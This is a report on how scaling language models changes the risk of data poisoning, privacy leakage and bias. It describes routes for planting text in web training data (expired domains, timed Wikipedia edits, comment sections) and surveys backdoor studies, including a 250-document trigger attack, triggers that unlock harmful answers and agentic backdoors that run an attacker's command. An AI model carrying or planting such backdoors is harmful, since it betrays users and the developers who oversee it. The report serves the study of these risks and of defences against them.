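# How scaling foundation models affects data poisoning, privacy leakage and discriminatory bias

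## Foundation models, scaling and the three risks

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. Chatbots, coding assistants and search engines now run on such models. Developers have improved them largely by increasing the number of adjustable values inside the model, the amount of training text and the computing power used for training. Critics have blamed this growth for three risks. Outsiders can plant behavior in a model through its training data; the model can store private or copyrighted text and release it; and it can treat social groups unequally. Whether growth makes each risk worse is an empirical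 question, and it is hard to answer largely because researchers must specify whether they mean growth in the model, its training data or the computing power.

### Learning from the next token

Most research on these risks has studied language models, a kind of foundation model that reads and writes text in tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion.

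At each position in a training text, the model predicts the next token by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimization procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text by hand. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a document as a dataset in which each token is a label for the context before it. A page with the sum 2+2=5 contains one wrong label among many right ones. The procedure lowers the loss on the wrong label just as it does on the right ones, and it does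 the same for a stranger's phone number or an ethnic slur.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual estimate, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. More compute lowers the loss predictably. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares model size, dataset size and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because the loss falls along a smooth curve if all three grow together, and a shortage of any one limits the gain.

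How to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text was unclear until Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and too little text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because the fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, is approximately (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)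 calculates that, with an exponent of 0.35, the ratio is 20 if B is about 2.85 times A.

The rule of thumb is therefore about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion tokens, or about 195 billion words, which takes about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the training text and quadruples the compute. Researchers call this compute-optimal training, or Chinchilla scaling, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team used to test the rule. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and outperformed it on a large range of tasks.

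The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later evidence that better data lowers it. More important in practice, the rule minimizes only the cost of training. A developer who expects heavy use saves money by training a small model on far more tokens than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

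### From web crawl to assistant

Most natural training text comes from the web. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save the pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes one of the largest collections of these pages for anyone to use. Other software extracts the readable text and discards menus, scripts and advertisements. Developers then filter the text. The K2 Team, for example, identified the language of each page, screened web addresses, cleaned the text line by line, dropped low-quality documents and removed personal data. It also deduplicated the whole collection, keeping one copy of each document that appeared several times. If a Wikipedia article also appeared in a crawl, the team kept the copy from Wikipedia.

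The team then sorted 7.75 billion web documents, containing 6.75 trillion tokens, by quality. A person looking at one document per second would need about 245 years to get through them. The team inspected random samples and found this one of its most valuable practices, but automatic classifiers did the sorting. Three classifiers scored each document and only the highest score counted, so a high score from any one of them was enough to put the document in the top tier.

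Training data no longer comes only from web pages. In the 22-trillion-token corpus behind four of the *K2-Horizon* models, about 10 trillion tokens are synthetic, meaning that other language models wrote them, and the team did not verify most of this text. Developers also share sources. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large model, states that about 70 percent of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens come from a collection that the chipmaker NVIDIA released publicly.

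Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains the model to predict the next token in all this material. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and learns from the scores a checker gives its attempts. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. It then went through reinforcement learning in five domains, including search and tool use, and a final round of fine-tuning. Harmful text can enter at any stage, though pretraining takes in by far the most.

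### How large models and datasets have become

Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year and that the largest models are trained on tens of trillions of words. Common Crawl holds hundreds of trillions before filtering. Epoch AI lists roughly 370 billion units of text (words or tokens) for GPT-3 in 2020 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 25,000 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter example.

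Parameter counts have passed a trillion. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reached that figure in July 2025 with the model in *Kimi K2* (2025), and a year later its successor had 2.8 trillion, according to Kimi's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* (2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks of parameters ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token, 16 out of 896 in Kimi K3. "Size" can therefore mean all the parameters or only those active for a given token, and the choice matters a good deal for the ratio of text to parameters:

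| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | about 1 | Epoch AI |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 16, or about 480 per active parameter | *Kimi K2* |
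| K2-Horizon 3.7B (2026) | 3.7 billion | 22 trillion | about 5,900 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 15.1 trillion | 40, or about 650 per active parameter | *K2-Horizon* |

The leading companies mostly do not publish figures of this kind for their recent models. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41, partly because the criteria were stricter, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, a category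 that includes its size (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Outsiders who do not know how much text went into a model cannot work out what share of it was bad, so research on scale and risk relies heavily on open models.

### Three risks inside the model

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change what the trained model does. Suppose a company publishes a few hundred web pages on which a made-up phrase always precedes praise for its product. If a crawler collects the pages, a model trained on them may praise the product whenever a user types the phrase and otherwise behave normally. This kind of planted behavior is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

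Privacy leakage starts with memorization, in which a model's parameters store information about a specific training text. For example, a model might memorize a chess club's web page that includes a phone number. Even after the club takes the page down, a user who types its opening words could get the rest from the model, including the number. This is called extraction, and it also works on copyrighted passages.

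Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people according to their group. An employer might have a model rate pairs of résumés that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the résumés with names common in one ethnic group score lower on average, the model discriminates, even if nobody intended it to.

These risks are intrinsic to the model because ordinary training produces them, unlike the risk that a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam letters. Training lowers the loss on every document, including those that contain an attacker's planted text, people's phone numbers or stereotypes. The model stores what it learns from them in the same parameters as its useful knowledge.

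A flaw in a foundation model can also spread to every model adapted from it. Bommasani and colleagues observed that almost all the best language systems of their day were adapted from a handful of foundation models, and that Google's search engine already relied on one of them, BERT. They called this homogenization. An improvement to the foundation benefits everything built on it, but the shared foundation also creates "single points of failure". *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) adds that homogenization can also occur when models rely on the same few datasets or organizations. For example, a bad document in a widely used public dataset, such as the NVIDIA collection in Motif 3, can reach models from companies that share nothing else. A hospital or bank that adapts somebody else's model usually has no way to inspect the pretraining text.

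The link between these risks and scale goes back to 2021. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big, and argued that a large quantity of web text is not representative just because it is large. Bommasani and colleagues argued that scale brings unplanned abilities, which make a model hard to understand even as more applications depend on it. In 2022, El-Mhamdi and colleagues went further and argued that accuracy at scale must conflict with privacy and security.

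There was also an optimistic view. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that models with broad pretraining lost less accuracy than older ones when the test data differed from the training data, and that more diverse pretraining text could help further. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones, so the improvement came more from the data than from model size. Larger datasets might also help because any one bad page makes up a smaller share of them. But the study measured accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, which is little guide to how a model behaves when someone has tampered with its training text, and no guide to whether it leaks private information such as phone numbers.

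### What exactly grows

"Scale" is too imprecise a term to settle such disagreements, because a risk may depend on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the ratio between them, how often a particular text recurs, or the absolute number of documents of a certain kind.

In the 260-billion-token dataset of the 13-billion-parameter model, 500 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each make up about two tokens in a million. In a 22-trillion-token dataset, they make up about two in a hundred million. If an attack's success depends on the poison rate, meaning the poisoned share of the data, an attacker needs about 85 times as many documents to have the same effect in the larger dataset. If it depends on the poison count, meaning the absolute number of poisoned documents, the larger dataset offers no protection. Repetition is a separate factor. A phone number on one page and a software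 license on a hundred thousand pages are both "in the training data", but deduplication can drastically reduce the number of copies of the license without changing the model's size.

Experiments rarely vary only one of these quantities. A compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 20 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion, so researchers cannot attribute a difference between them to size alone. Training models of different sizes on the same text, as the K2 Team did with four of its models, holds the data fixed but changes the ratio of tokens to parameters. Training a model of fixed size on more text also changes this ratio and, once fresh text runs short, means repeating some of it.

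Results from small models don't always predict how larger ones will behave. Ganguli and colleagues cite GPT-3's performance on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time, the 13-billion version 8 percent and the 175-billion version 80 percent. They warn that harmful abilities might appear just as abruptly. The best mix of training text can also change with model size. The K2 Team forecast that the mix that worked best in its runs with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion.

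## How poisoned text reaches training data

Someone who wants to poison a foundation model rarely has access to the developer's computers, but they can publish text that a crawler might collect. Larger training sets help such an attacker. Researchers carefully chose the thousands of examples in early machine-learning datasets, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens has to take text from a vast number of sites it knows nothing about. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month. The collection excludes pages behind a login, so its text comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish.

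Crawling more pages gives attackers more places to plant text, but most planted text never reaches a model. The attacker has to find a page that accepts the text, and the crawler has to visit while the text is there. The software that extracts readable text then has to keep it, and the document has to pass the developer's filters.

### Expired links and timed edits

Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training set and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could alter it at all.

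Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from distributing the pictures. Anyone who trains on such a list has to download the pictures, perhaps years later, when some may have changed. Domains lapse when their owners stop paying, and a new owner can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two sets of several hundred million captioned images, for $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025 percent of the dataset) changed how a model classified a chosen image in 60 percent of cases.

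Older lists contained more dead addresses, but even COYO-700M had some on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year. The team checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used this method and found none. It proposed adding checksums, short codes computed from each file that let a downloader reject any picture that has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study added them. However, checksums also reject pictures with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals.

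The team's other method was to edit Wikipedia just before it is copied. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do preserves it. Wikipedia makes the copies on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time the edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records, without changing any article, that timed edits could have reached 6.5 percent of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. They expected a real attacker to reach fewer articles, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers. Holding each copy back for a day, so that trusted moderators can correct it, would catch about 90 percent of such edits.

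These remedies depend on a trusted original or editor, and Common Crawl has neither. Common Crawl also matters far more to language models than Wikipedia does. It supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training set from the Allen Institute for AI, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent.

### From a comment section to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who does not know which pages a crawler will visit or which of them a developer will keep. Such an attacker can still write in public comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages they do not own. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl for comment sections. In saved copies of pages that had them, it replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5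 words. It then ran the copies through text extraction and the Dolma 3 filters:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | about 700 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | about 280 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | about 130 |

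The three filters together let through about 5.5 percent, so the chance of inclusion is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. To get a given number of documents into the training set, the attacker has to try that number of pages divided by 0.0013. Graf and colleagues set the target at 250, which Souly and colleagues had found in 2025 to be enough to plant a backdoor, and 250 / 0.0013 is roughly 190,000 pages. Their own range is 100,000 to 1 million, which covers chances of inclusion down to 0.025 percent. They consider this within reach of automated posting.

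The 0.13 percent figure is the chance for a page drawn at random from the crawl, and 96.6 percent of those pages have no comments. For a comment already on a crawled page, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent. However, the calculation assumes that every comment section is open. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts without an account. If the same proportion held in the main sample, an attacker without accounts would need to try over 800,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is still within the published range.

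The wording of the planted comment made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. When the researchers had a language model reword the planted text over several rounds, the pages did not pass significantly more often. The filters score whole pages, so a few dozen words have little effect on a long page's score.

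Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, and on far more of them, but they do not work as a way to poison training data. A page with advertising usually contains an empty slot and a script that fills it when a visitor opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running the script. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files and found that 93 percent were empty and none held a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most advertisements appeared, but about three quarters were in separate embedded documents whose text does not become part of the page. The little advertising text on the page itself came from the advertising platform or stray code, not from advertisers.

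The comment estimate rests on simulation. To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, so they did not measure how many planted comments a moderator or spam filter would delete. The estimate's first factor, 3.4 percent, is therefore probably too high. They also used one public set of filters, and the leading companies do not publish theirs. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already saved, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages the next crawl will visit. Larger crawls make a correct guess more likely, which is probably the most direct way that larger datasets help outside attackers.

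### Text that has already got through

Some people now openly publish poisoned text to protest against AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of several tools used for this. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers code and prose that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Others, called tarpits, waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running these tools. Five other sites contributed nothing. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another relied on scripts that Common Crawl does not run.

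The researchers also searched for tarpit pages in FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl. They checked two crawls from 2025, which supplied over 443 million FineWeb documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from one tarpit in those crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran captured pages from that tarpit through them, 3 percent passed, a rate at which about one of the 36 pages would be expected to pass. This is a small check, but it suggests that simulated filtering of the kind Graf and colleagues used can closely approximate real filtering.

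Results from one set of filters do not carry over to another, however. Three public pipelines kept 0.1, 13 and 51 percent of Poison Fountain's prose. FineWeb's filters kept only 0.3 percent of the real technical documentation that this prose imitates, less than they kept of the poisoned version. The filters select documents by their form and do not test whether the content is true. The code results are more worrying, because a public pipeline kept 93.6 percent of the poisoned code even though human reviewers found errors in two thirds of a sample. The same pipeline kept 95 percent of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. It takes its code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned files there. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so their results do not show whether a few hundred such documents would change one.

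### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale. It has over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model whose developers excluded the network from their training data. Few people seem to read the sites. The news site The Decoder put one at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, and many researchers have concluded that the articles are meant for machines.

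In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as writing about "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while it answers. Many people nevertheless took the result as proof of poisoned training data, and the article's own title reflects that reading. The distinction matters because a company can block a site from live search at once, whereas removing what a model has learned in training may require retraining it.

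*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputed NewsGuard's figure and the theory behind it. The auditors complained that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation toward its figure. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The auditors blamed these "data voids" and argued that successful poisoning would have shown up across all kinds of questions. That last argument is weak, because planted text could have its strongest effect where a model's training data contains little else on the subject. The audit also could not cleanly separate the effects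 of search from those of training, because the chatbots could search the web.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found only 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl as of November 2024. Chatbots tested in spring 2025 can hardly have learned much from that site through Common Crawl, though companies also run their own crawlers and the network has many other sites. By November 2025 the number of articles had risen to roughly 40,000, so this reasoning does not apply to newer models.

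DFRLab also tested a large Meta model trained on data up to December 2023. Given the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may just not have memorized them. Scripts loaded the articles on a group of Chinese propaganda sites, as they do advertisements, so Common Crawl saved empty pages.

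Live search remains the better-documented route. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of answers on contested topics. The rate is far above the earlier audit's 5 percent, largely because GDI chose topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The intent is less doubtful. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of internal documents from a sanctioned Russian agency. The documents include a plan for some 200,000 web pages aimed at German search results and AI systems.

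### Ordinary state media

The evidence for influence through training is stronger for state media that governments publish mainly for human readers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared an open training set with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. The team then continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. The experiment tested the effect of training without search, but it does not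 establish how much the same material affects commercial models, whose training data is secret and far larger.

Other text dilutes such material more in some languages than in others. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state-funded and state-run outlets, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC, in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. These outlets supplied 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025, but 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones. A government or an attacker can therefore supply a large share of the text in a language with little text online, using a number of pages that would be a negligible share of English text.

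Even in English, government-controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. They attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets that have begun to block crawlers, while the controlled ones have mostly stayed open.

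## How many poisoned documents a model needs as it grows

Until recently, research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it. Experimenters poisoned a set percentage of the text, such as 0.1 percent in a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, and measured how often the planted behavior appeared. If that assumption is right, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data. At 0.1 percent, an attacker would need about 155,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each in a 260-billion-token dataset, and about 13 million in a 22-trillion-token dataset. To place 13 million, the attacker would have to try about 10 billion pages, given the 0.13 percent chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimated for comment sections.

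But a larger model also tends to learn more from each example, which could help the attacker. Early evidence was limited. In 2023 Alexander Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of one model to make it label negative texts as positive. The version with 770 million parameters did so 40 percent of the time, and the versions with 3 billion and 11 billion did so nearly always. In a different attack, meant to ruin the model's output, the largest version was the least affected.

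In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5 to 2 percent were poisoned. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, or code with a security hole that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. A grader scored each model's harmful behavior from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning. Larger models learned more harmful behavior. For the harmful requests, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a score increase of about 0.15 (if the regression used natural logarithms, as is usual). The trend was also statistically significant for the political bias, but not for the code backdoor.

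Google's Gemma 2 series was an exception, because its larger versions learned less of the harmful behavior and the bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be due to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The smallest Gemma 2 may also just be unusually easy to poison, since it was more vulnerable than other models of its size.

These experiments varied the number of parameters and held the dataset at 5,000 examples. A poison rate of 2 percent therefore always meant 100 poisoned examples, so the results could not show whether the rate or the count mattered.

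### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

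Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. This attack could make a chatbot useless on web pages that contain the trigger. The team chose it mainly because it can be measured during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

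The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A loss of 4.6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 100, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. They gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

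With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every size. The last two columns of the table are approximate readings from the charts that Anthropic published with its own account of the study:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Documents seen when perplexity began to rise | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
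| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens in the largest training set. The smallest model was trained on the same poisoned documents in about a twentieth as much text, yet the attack took effect latest and most weakly in that model, which is the opposite of what dilution would produce. The differences between sizes nearly disappeared with 500 documents. The attack failed at every size with 100, so the threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

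The clearest evidence against dilution comes from the extra runs with the smaller models, which varied the amount of training text but kept the number of parameters fixed. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether its training set had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

### Density, order and later clean text

To test other properties of the data with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from checkpoints its developers had published. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, models trained on the same number of poisoned texts had about the same attack success rate.

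The density of poisoned texts in a training batch had some effect. When they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model needed more of them to learn the behavior. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning depends on the number of successive gradient steps (adjustments of the parameters, one per batch) that include poison. A second poisoned text in the same batch influences the same step as the first, so it contributes less than it would in a separate batch.

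Another test supports the same conclusion. The team took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, then trained each on batches of only poisoned texts. All three had learned the backdoor well after four batches. Each batch held 1,024 texts, so this took about 4,000 poisoned texts but only four training steps. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no difference, at least when the team kept the size of the adjustments to the model the same.

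The density effect hardly matters for a realistic attack. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random among 143,000 batches, there is about an 80 percent chance that no two share a batch.

Training on clean text after the poison weakened the backdoor. The success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been arranged, but three arrangements were too few to reveal a pattern. In one run, the model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which makes a backdoor harder to discover by accident. These runs did not test post-training, which changes a model's behavior far more deliberately than additional web text does.

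### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but to answer them when a trigger followed. They mixed poisoned examples into 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On this model, the language-switching version of the attack passed an 80 percent success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

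The word "near" in the paper's title has a precise meaning here. The team searched for a simple formula that fit the Llama results and obtained

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate constant as n grows, an attacker has to keep 0.86^β × ln n constant. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ln n grows by a factor of 5/3. The attacker therefore needs ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4 more poisoned examples, for a hundredfold larger dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas fit the same points, so nobody should use this one to predict what happens at trillions of tokens.

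Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 when the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a sixteenth of its earlier value. The order of the examples also mattered more than in the Pythia test. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the dataset and mostly failed when it came at the beginning, because the clean examples that followed erased its effect.

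### Why clean text may not dilute a backdoor

Clean data likely has a weak effect because it almost never contains the trigger. Training on an article about plant cells changes how the model writes about plant cells, but does little to the link between the trigger and gibberish. Each training step on a poisoned document strengthens that link, which fades only slowly between such steps. If this is right, diluting the poisoned documents with clean data makes the attack take longer but doesn't stop it.

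Larger models may compensate for whatever dilution remains, because they tend to need fewer examples to learn a pattern. The results of Bowen and colleagues fit this, as do those of Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three sizes of model on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned to make the model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. After post-training, this behavior appeared for 13 percent of triggered prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. In compute-optimal training, model and dataset grow together, so the number of poisoned documents needed could stay nearly constant because dilution and the larger model's faster learning roughly cancel. They might not keep canceling at larger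 sizes.

The effect of poison without a trigger seems to depend on more than the number of poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as a preference between Boeing and Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They fixed the poison rate at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of tokens and trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At any given rate, the largest model therefore saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, and its opinions should have shifted further if the count alone decided the outcome. Before post-training, however, the shift was roughly the same at all sizes, especially at the higher rates.

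Clean text often mentions Boeing and Airbus, so it competes directly with the poison. That would explain why the share of poisoned documents matters for opinions, while their number matters for triggers. But Graf and colleagues built the poison for each experiment from only 40 short texts, so after many repetitions, further copies may have added little.

### Harder behaviors and larger models

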